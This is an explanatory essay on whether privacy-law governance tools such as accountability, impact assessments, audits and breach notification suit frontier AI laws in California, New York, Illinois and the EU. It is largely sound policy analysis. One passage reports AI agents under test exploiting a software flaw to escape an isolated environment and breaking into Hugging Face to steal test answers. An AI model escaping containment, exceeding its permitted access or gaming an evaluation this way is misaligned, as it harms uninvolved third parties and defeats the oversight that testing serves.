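# Using data protection governance tools to regulate AI safety

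## Privacy law's governance tools and the new laws on frontier AI

Data protection law, which Americans usually call privacy law, regulates what organisations do with information about people. Over roughly the past two decades, it has developed governance tools that require organisations to run compliance programmes, assess risks before they act, let outsiders check their work and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have placed similar duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. But the AI laws address very different harms: mass casualties, billion-dollar damage and models that escape their developers' control. Whether tools made for data protection can help prevent these harms depends a good deal on the details of both bodies of law, starting with whom they cover and what they require.

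### Data protection and the accountability principle

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the most influential privacy law. It protects personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes medical records, as well as IP addresses and location traces that someone could link to an individual. Most of the duties fall on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Controllers can be of any size, from a dental practice to Google. A shop that keeps its customers' orders on a cloud company's servers is a controller, while the cloud company, which follows the shop's instructions, is a "processor" and has fewer duties.

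Every EU member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces the GDPR. The authority investigates complaints and can fine a controller or order it to stop processing personal data.

Accountability is the principle that connects the GDPR's tools. Article 5 lists the principles for handling personal data, such as collecting it for a stated purpose, keeping no more than the purpose needs, and keeping it secure. It then makes the controller responsible for complying with them and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The duty to demonstrate compliance is the more important part. Suppose an authority suspects that too many people in a hospital can open patients' files. Without an accountability rule, the authority would have to prove it. Under the GDPR, the hospital must already hold the evidence: a record of what data it processes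 and why, its rules on access, and its reasons for thinking those rules adequate. If it has no such evidence, it has broken the law, even if no file ever leaked.

Article 24 of the GDPR requires a controller to take measures that fit the likelihood and severity of the harm to people. It leaves the choice of measures largely to the controller, which knows its own systems better than any authority does. But a controller could learn to produce good documents without protecting people well.

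### The American counterparts

The United States has no general federal privacy statute and adopted similar tools piecemeal. California's breach notification law, which took effect in July 2003, required companies to tell residents when an unauthorised person had acquired certain unencrypted information about them. By 2018 every other state had passed a similar law.

The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency with a general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. When a company breaks its own privacy promises or secures data poorly, the FTC usually settles through a consent order, which often lasts 20 years. A typical order requires the company to run a security or privacy programme and pay an outside assessor to examine it. These duties can be stricter than anything in the GDPR, but they bind only the company that signed.

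The California Consumer Privacy Act, in effect since January 2020, is closer to the European model. It gives residents the right to see and delete their data. Since voters amended it in 2020, a dedicated state agency has helped enforce it. Unlike the GDPR, it exempts most small firms. It applies to businesses with annual revenue above a threshold, originally $25 million, and to smaller ones that trade in personal data on a large scale.

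Put together, European and American privacy law offer these tools:

- A written programme sets out an organisation's policies for protecting data and assigns the work of carrying them out.
- A data protection officer monitors compliance from inside the organisation, and the GDPR protects that person from instructions and from dismissal for doing so.
- An impact assessment documents the risks of an activity, and the measures against them, before the activity starts.
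- An independent audit puts the organisation's safeguards, or its claims about them, in front of someone from outside.
- Breach notification obliges the organisation to tell a regulator, the people affected, or both, that personal data were lost, exposed or stolen.
- A regulator stands behind all of this with powers to investigate, to order changes and to fine.

### California, New York and Illinois

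The American laws on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) are also state laws, and California again came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The year before, he vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final form on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

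The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template, and their definitions match nearly word for word. SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defines a "foundation model" as one that was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

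Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report what the statutes call critical safety incidents, and refrain from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, whether or not those models have been released. A start-up with heavy investment but little revenue could therefore train a model as dangerous as any large developer's and stay on the lighter tier until its revenue grew enough.

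"Catastrophic risk" has a precise meaning in all three states. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
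- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. In New York, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

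Computing power and revenue determine which developers must comply with the law, so even one that has never hurt anyone has the full set of duties. The harm figures of 50 people and $1 billion define the kind of risk that these developers must look for, manage and describe. The requirement that the harm come from a "single incident" narrows this considerably. A model that contributed to one death in each of a hundred unrelated incidents would not meet the definition.

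Older notes on New York's law give different numbers. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier bill that applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing and defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people. The March 2026 amendment repealed that text. The current version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and "more than fifty people". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now share one definition of catastrophic risk.

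The later state laws differ from the earlier ones mostly by adding requirements. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contact people. New York divides the cost of running its scheme among the large developers.

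Privacy law has already tried this sort of registration. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required controllers to notify authorities of their processing, but the GDPR dropped the general duty because it had produced a lot of paperwork without reliably improving protection. That experience probably has little bearing on frontier AI, because a register of large frontier developers would be short, while a register of every organisation that handles personal data has so many entries that they go largely unread.

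As of December 2026, only California's law is in effect, having started on 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* postpones the framework requirement and the audits to 1 January 2028. The Illinois delay will matter less than it seems for most large developers, because California already requires a framework with the same contents.

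No state gave the job to a privacy regulator, although California has one. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, whose web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. Illinois also chose its emergency management agency, alongside the Attorney General. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will have power to write further rules.

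A threshold set in computing operations will become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer each year and recommend whether to change them. The legislature would have to pass any change.

### The EU AI Act

The European counterpart is part of the AI Act, a much larger statute adopted in 2024 that regulates many uses of AI. The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, a term roughly equivalent to "foundation models" in the American statutes. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all such providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The duties concerning catastrophic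 harm apply only to models "with systemic risk".

A model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities". *Article 51* presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which the American states cannot do. The class is small even at the lower threshold. The Commission estimates that training one such model costs tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies develop them.

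The EU's definition of systemic risk, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, whether through the models' reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no threshold for casualties or financial damage, and is much wider and vaguer than the American definition. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a model that exposed private information across the continent could in principle count as a systemic risk. Under the state laws, the same event would count only if it also fitted one of the listed kinds of conduct and passed the harm threshold.

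Providers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act states these duties only briefly, so the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet them. Providers that sign and follow the code have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission. Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. Meta must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance some other way.

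The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, had no enforcement powers for the first year. It spent that year collecting information and holding what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that postpones other parts of the AI Act, does not directly affect these powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendment was still being negotiated.

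| Law | Who must comply | Harm in view | Dates of effect | Who receives reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
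| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed over 10^25 operations) | No figure; significant effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026; older models August 2027 | AI Office |

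### The federal bill

Congress has not passed an equivalent. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a national, risk-based framework. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral on the day it was introduced.

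The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion and adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangerous conduct, but it defines its tiers of developers differently. A large frontier developer would be one that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would cover many of the well-funded start-ups that the states' revenue test misses, though not a laboratory with no sales. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also face assessment by independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. An Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so the law could come to cover fewer developers, and extending it to smaller ones would require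 an act of Congress.

The states have prepared for possible federal rules. In California and New York, the office that receives incident reports may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that declares its intent to follow that standard, and does so, satisfies the state's reporting duty. Illinois accepts compliance with a designated federal standard in place of its whole Act, provided that the standard requires independent third-party audits, a condition the other two states do not impose.

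## What AI law took from privacy law and what it took from elsewhere

The new AI laws share many duties with older privacy laws. Legislators sometimes copied these duties from privacy law, but they could also have found advance risk assessment and accident reporting in the rules for aircraft, medical devices or banks. Privacy law's track record is relevant to any AI duty that closely resembles one of its own, regardless of where that duty came from. A duty's origin still matters because it shows what problem the duty was first meant to solve.

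The strongest evidence that one statute borrowed from another is an explicit cross-reference. Copied wording is nearly as strong if the phrase is unusual. Drafting history can show who proposed a clause and why. Statements by drafters and advocates are weaker evidence, since politicians pick comparisons that will persuade people. One well-documented example of borrowing is the GDPR's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, which legislators elsewhere, including in some US states, adopted in their own laws, according to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023).

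### The mixed parentage of the EU AI Act

The AI Act borrows most clearly from the GDPR in Article 27, which requires public bodies, and some private companies such as lenders that score people's creditworthiness, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk AI system. Under the original paragraph 4, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, this assessment "shall complement" the GDPR's impact assessment where the two overlap. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, amended that paragraph. Under the current text, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an organisation may refer to the relevant parts of its GDPR assessment or paste them in.

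The drafting history also connects the two assessments. The European Parliament proposed the new one as Article 29a, and the legal consultancy AWO (2023) examined it alongside the GDPR's version in an opinion on gaps in the existing safeguards. According to *AI Omnibus* by ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms, there was a risk during the 2026 negotiations that the GDPR assessment would in effect replace the new one. ECNL objects that organisations do not publish their GDPR assessments and rarely cover the full range of fundamental rights in them. The digital rights network EDRi warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that cross-referencing in the final text could become a shortcut that narrows the new assessment to data protection risks.

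Article 27 matters little for catastrophic risk, though. It applies to organisations that use AI in particular settings. The duties for models with systemic risk are in Article 55, which does not mention the GDPR.

The AI Act resembles the GDPR in two other ways. Both laws set maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, and both bind companies outside Europe (*Safety Compliance*, 2025). The GDPR protects everyone who is physically in the EU, so a foreign website has to comply or block European visitors (*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The AI Act's drafters very probably had the GDPR in mind. But EU competition law has tied fines to turnover since 1962, so the resemblance alone does not prove that they took these features from the GDPR.

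Most of the rules on high-risk systems come from EU product safety law rather than privacy law. A manufacturer of lifts or medical devices must show, through a conformity assessment, that its product meets certain essential requirements before selling it. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU, but must keep monitoring it. The Commission's 2021 proposal adapted this system for AI, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Parliament then added a fundamental rights agenda despite pressure from the Commission, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), which is why a law about product safety contains an assessment similar to the GDPR's impact assessment.

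The systemic-risk rules were added late and fit neither tradition well. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) traces them to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2021 proposal required little of chatbots beyond transparency. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed stricter duties for "high impact" models. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was supposed to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, but negotiators agreed on a version of the Spanish proposal that December.

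### Where the American laws came from

The stated models for California's SB 53 came from outside privacy law, even in an analysis by a committee that handles privacy bills. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from July, lists three inspirations for how the bill decided which developers to cover: SB 1047, the EU AI Act, and the report of a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. For the duty to publish risk assessments, the working group drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

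The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act also looked beyond privacy law. When the state Senate passed the bill in June 2025, Senator Andrew Gounardes compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). Two months later, Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores presented companies' signatures on the EU's code of practice as proof that the New York bill was workable (Gounardes, 2025, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*).

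The best-documented borrowing is the frontier AI framework, which comes from AI companies' own safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within a year. These policies name dangerous capabilities to test for and safeguards to apply if a model has them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (June 2024) defended that bill's risk assessments as broadly matching "procedures these developers already claim to implement". SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill digest on CalMatters. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York lets a developer meet its reporting duty for a new model in a "system card or model card". These are the companies' own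 names for documents they were already publishing.

The FTC has also long treated the voluntary promises in companies' privacy policies as enforceable. AI law does not appear to have borrowed the idea from the FTC, since neither of the two California analyses credits it. The approach has the same weakness in both fields, because companies that expect to be held to their promises have a reason to promise less.

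SB 1047 took a term from financial auditing. The bill would have required auditors to issue certified reports that included an assessment of the developer's "internal controls", according to Inside Global Tech. Accountants use that term for the checks inside a company that keep its financial records accurate.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) drew on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity to propose a system for reporting AI incidents. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. In transport, including aviation, independent boards investigate the root causes of accidents, and regulators use their findings to write safety measures. In cybersecurity, the US government had moved from voluntary standards towards mandatory reporting in selected areas. The paper recommended combining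 mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents. The state laws adopted mandatory reporting and a channel for public reports, but did not create an investigation board like those in transport.

### The 72-hour deadline

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The GDPR also gives controllers 72 hours to notify the authority of a data breach, but New York could also have taken the deadline from American cybersecurity rules. The Defense Department imposed it on certain contractors in 2013, before the EU adopted the GDPR. New York's Department of Financial Services set it for banks and insurers in 2017, and Congress chose it for critical infrastructure in 2022.

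New York's deadline for frontier AI developers to report incidents is worded more like cybersecurity rules than like the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the clock starts when a controller becomes aware of a breach. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The state Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity rule also counts from a determination, and the 2022 federal cybersecurity statute counts from when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

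That department now receives the AI reports too, but it cannot be the source of the 72-hour deadline. The RAISE Act already included the deadline when the legislature passed it in June 2025, and that version sent the reports to the Attorney General. The closest earlier source is SB 1047. Its June 2024 version gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident, and a later version added the words about reasonable belief.

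It is unclear where SB 1047's drafters got the number for their reporting deadline, and commentators have not settled the question. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* likens New York's deadline to cybersecurity breach reporting, while MultiState's nearly identical *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* likens it to data breach reporting. The deadline may well have come from both bodies of law.

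### Should AI law copy privacy law?

Some people have argued that legislators should deliberately copy privacy law. In *How Congress Should Regulate AI in the Short-term*, published in Kennedy School Review, law professor Kevin Frazier and privacy and cybersecurity attorney Mari Dugas proposed data breach law as the model for regulating existential risk from AI. They argue that cyberattacks are inevitable because attackers have more resources and better technology than their targets. State breach laws therefore push companies to prepare for attacks and respond well. Frazier and Dugas want Congress to take the same approach to AI by finding out how likely and how severe the worst scenarios are, and penalising companies that monitor them poorly.

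Frazier and Dugas single out two features of breach law. In 34 states, a company with a written information security policy gets some relief from the detailed notification rules. A company in Virginia, for example, can notify people under its own procedures if these are consistent with the statute's timing. Many states also exempt companies that already comply with federal privacy rules for healthcare or finance. Frazier and Dugas like this exemption because the regulators of a particular industry are closer to it than a legislature is and can probably adapt faster.

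They would also improve on breach law in three ways:

- Regulators need more technical expertise, which government specialists could gain by spending months or even years inside AI companies.
- Penalties must be large and likely enough that companies cannot treat them as a cost of doing business.
- Congress should set one federal standard. A patchwork of state laws does force companies to move more carefully, they concede, but states with strict laws then resist a weaker national one.

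The state AI laws contain rough equivalents of both features. Large developers write their own frameworks, and developers can follow a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's. There is no sign that legislators got either idea from Frazier and Dugas. Their proposal is most persuasive as a way to gather information. Its premise is harder to accept. A society that treats data breaches as inevitable can survive thousands of them and improve its defences each time, but there is no assurance that it could do the same with existential catastrophes.

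Keith Enright, Google's former chief privacy officer, makes a more modest case in Bloomberg Government's *Europe’s Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025). He argues that the skills companies developed to demonstrate GDPR compliance gave them many of the tools they need for newer laws, and that this will be true of the AI Act over time. The head of Jus Mundi, a legal search company, reports that using its existing teams let it prepare early without much extra cost. This is good evidence about paperwork and coordination but much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, since a team that can map a company's data flows may not know how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

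The British law firm Bristows is more sceptical in *Are data protection governance frameworks a good model for AI governance?* It grants that inventories, documentation and cooperation between departments are useful in both fields, but argues that the core of the AI Act's high-risk regime has little in common with the GDPR. Conformity assessment depends on technical standards and certification bodies, and the GDPR's attempt to create a market for certification and codes of conduct was a notable failure. Bristows suspects that companies are partly trying to get more return from programmes they have already paid for.

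This objection is strong for high-risk systems, but Bristows confined its argument to those. The comparison is different for frontier models, because few controllers adopted the GDPR's codes of conduct, whereas most of the relevant providers have signed the AI Act's code of practice. It probably helps that there are few such providers and that the AI Office can check each one.

Wolff and colleagues are more concerned with enforcement. A data protection authority can establish a GDPR violation by showing that a company trained a model on personal data without a lawful basis. It is much less clear how a regulator would prove that a developer did too little to reduce risks, especially when companies define their own standards. Many of the largest GDPR fines were for data breaches, which regulators could already punish under the 1995 directive. Wolff and colleagues infer that regulators may be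 slow to use new powers and could rely on the GDPR against AI companies instead, leaving the AI Act largely symbolic.

The final Act gives the AI Office a more specific list of duties to enforce than the draft did. The American states partly addressed the problem of proof by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an enforcer can compare a developer's conduct with its framework. This does not help when the framework is weak.

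### Compliance costs for small firms

A common objection to the privacy model is that the GDPR hurt small companies most. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente tested this in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), comparing companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to European consumers. Exposure to the GDPR reduced profits by about 8% and sales by about 2% on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Fixed costs, such as a lawyer or a compliance officer, take up a bigger share of a small firm's budget.

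The same could happen with AI rules. Alesya Nasimova, who heads privacy at the financial technology company Brex, told Bloomberg Government that companies without a GDPR programme face a "double-whammy", because they have to build one before they can comply with the AI Act.

The frontier laws do not cover truly small firms. The committee that amended SB 53 in July 2025 added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Developers below the threshold still have lighter duties, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model is hardly a small firm. DWT points out that companies that only use or build on someone else's model have no duties under New York's law.

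The reply works, but the exemption could leave out dangerous models, since a developer with low revenue can still build one. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted, or more so. SB 53, which he did sign, also leaves out smaller models that may be dangerous.

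## How catastrophic harm differs from the loss of personal data

Privacy law's tools suit harms like the typical data breach, which is one of thousands, hurts people the company can already identify, and leaves them some time to protect themselves. The harms that frontier AI laws address share few of these features, and each difference weakens some tools more than others.

### Undoing the harm and warning the victims

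When thieves copy a database of card numbers, most of the damage has yet to happen. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) treats the loss of personal data as damaging in itself, but also as something that may lead to financial and social losses. In the meantime, a bank can cancel the cards, and customers can change their passwords or freeze their credit files. Some data, such as a leaked diagnosis, cannot be made private again, but money and effort can repair much of the usual loss.

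Nobody can undo fifty deaths, and it is very hard to contain a pathogen that has started to spread or to recall a dangerous model once thieves have put a copy online. Preventive tools therefore matter much more than fines imposed afterwards.

Most catastrophic harms also differ from data breaches in that the government needs the warning more than the victims do. A data breach notice is useful because the person who receives it can act on it. Someone who learns that a model helped a stranger make a nerve agent can do very little, while the police or a health ministry can do a good deal.

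Cyberattacks are an exception, because a quick public warning could limit an AI-run attack. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance claims, describes how the NotPetya malware spread from company to company in 2017. As word got round, firms that it had not yet reached switched off their computers.

It is sometimes unclear whom to warn after an attack on an AI system. In an ordinary data breach, investigators can usually count the missing records and list the people concerned. *A new day has dawned* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this with attacks on AI systems themselves. If someone corrupts the training data of a credit-scoring model, the model may misjudge thousands of applicants even though nobody has taken any records. Breach notification statutes may therefore not cover such an attack.

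### Victims with no tie to the company

When a company loses personal data, the people affected are often its customers, patients or employees. The company has their addresses. Customers who lose trust in it can leave, which gives it a commercial reason to be careful. Credit bureaus and data brokers are exceptions, because they hold records on millions of people who never chose to deal with them.

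Unlike most people whose personal data is lost, most people killed in an AI-assisted attack would probably have no connection to the developer. They could not have bargained with it or switched to a competitor. If their families sued, the developer might be unable to pay for harm on that scale.

A small example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) stresses that the incident harmed an uninvolved third party before OpenAI had finished its internal testing.

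### What regulators can learn from counting

Privacy regulators have many breaches to learn from. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports an average of 443 breach notifications a day across the European countries that publish figures, or about 160,000 in the year to January 2026. DLA Piper extrapolated some of the national figures.

With this many breaches, a regulator can easily measure their rate. If breaches happen independently and at a constant rate, a count of N breaches will typically differ from the expected number by about √N through chance alone, so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√N. For 10,000 breaches in a year, that is about 1%. If a new rule then cut breaches by a tenth, the drop would be much too large to attribute to chance.

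Catastrophes are too rare for us to estimate their rate precisely from a few years of records. Suppose that five years pass without one. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in five years is e^(−5r). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/5, or 0.6 a year.

Five years without a catastrophe cannot rule out a rate as high as 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months, though this is an upper limit and not an estimate. To rule out more than one a century with the same confidence, a regulator would need 300 years without a catastrophe. The regulator also could not tell whether its rules were working. If a law halved the risk from one catastrophe in 50 years to one in 100, the chance of a decade without one would rise only from 82% to 90%.

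The bound also assumes a constant rate, which is unrealistic because AI capabilities keep changing. Most of those five quiet years would have involved models much weaker than the latest ones. If only the last six months involved models as capable as today's, the bound rises to 3/0.5, or 6 a year, which is too high to be useful.

Access to the models changes too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. A capability that a few companies control today could be available to almost anyone within a year. Better safeguards could reduce the risk over the same period, but nobody can tell from a record without catastrophes which effect is stronger.

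Breach rates are not constant either. The European figure of 443 a day was up 22% from 363 the year before, while the 1/√N formula gives a random error of only about 0.25% for a count that large. DLA Piper is unsure why, but suggests more cyberattacks, media attention and new reporting laws. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found that daily counts in American data varied more than they would if breaches were independent and occurred at a constant rate, perhaps because each kind of breach has its own rate. The true error is therefore somewhat larger than 1/√N.

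A regulator that sees many events can notice when their rate changes and measure it again. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether data breaches in the United States were becoming more common. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, suspected that breach databases had grown partly because of new reporting laws, more press coverage and additional sources. They instead used notifications that companies had sent to the attorneys general of eight states under known rules, and corrected for breaches that had not yet been reported. The frequency of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose in all eight states.

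An AI regulator has no events to count, so it has to rely on forecasts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, includes forecasting. Companies that sign it agree to consider research trends when they identify risks, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far.

### Many small breaches and a few enormous ones

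Even in privacy, an exact count of breaches does not measure the damage. Edwards and colleagues studied 2,253 publicised American breaches from 2005 to 2015. The median size was 383 records for negligent breaches and 3,141 for deliberate ones. The largest, at the payment processor Heartland, exposed 130 million card numbers.

Maillart and Sornette had found a similar pattern in 956 breaches, mostly American, from 2000 to 2008. Above about 70,000 records, the chance that a breach involved at least V records fell in proportion to 1/V^0.7, so breaches at least ten times as large were only about five times as rare (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Because the exponent is below 1, a few giant breaches account for most of the records, and the average breach size tends to keep rising as more breaches are counted.

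Edwards and colleagues fitted a different curve, the log-normal, which does have a stable long-run average. They note that the two curves are indistinguishable for the largest breaches. Under either curve, annual totals are a poor guide to whether breaches are getting worse. An industry report implied a 282% rise in the number of records exposed from 2012 to 2013. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no underlying trend, they saw increases of that size in about 18% of year-to-year comparisons.

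The newest work, by Henderson and colleagues, studies incidents that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to identify more than 150 of these in insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They ranked the incidents by number of victims and found that an incident with ten times as many victims was about 5.5 times as rare, which is close to what Maillart and Sornette found for single breaches. Extrapolating from this, they estimate that an incident 100 times the size of the 2023 attack on users of the MOVEit file-transfer software should happen about once in 206 years, which they consider encouraging for insurers.

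The 206-year estimate is less reassuring than it sounds. Its standard deviation was 621 years, and a log-normal curve fitted the data about as well as the curve used for the extrapolation. The frequency of a giant incident therefore remains very uncertain, even with data on 150 smaller ones.

Four incidents in the claims data cost roughly $1 billion or more. The state AI laws also set their damage threshold at $1 billion, but the comparison is loose because their definition of catastrophic risk has other conditions too. Four events are enough to estimate a crude rate for cyber losses of that size, with an error of about 50%, but there is no comparable record for mass deaths involving AI.

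### Details that could help an attacker

A company has usually fixed the vulnerability by the time it announces a data breach, and its notice mostly describes which data was lost. The notice may embarrass the company, but it seldom helps another thief. But a full account of how someone got a model to help with a biological weapon could serve as instructions for doing it again. The same method might also work on other companies' models before anyone fixed them.

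California therefore exempts critical safety incident reports from public records requests. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety as the reasons. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that late amendments had also removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure.

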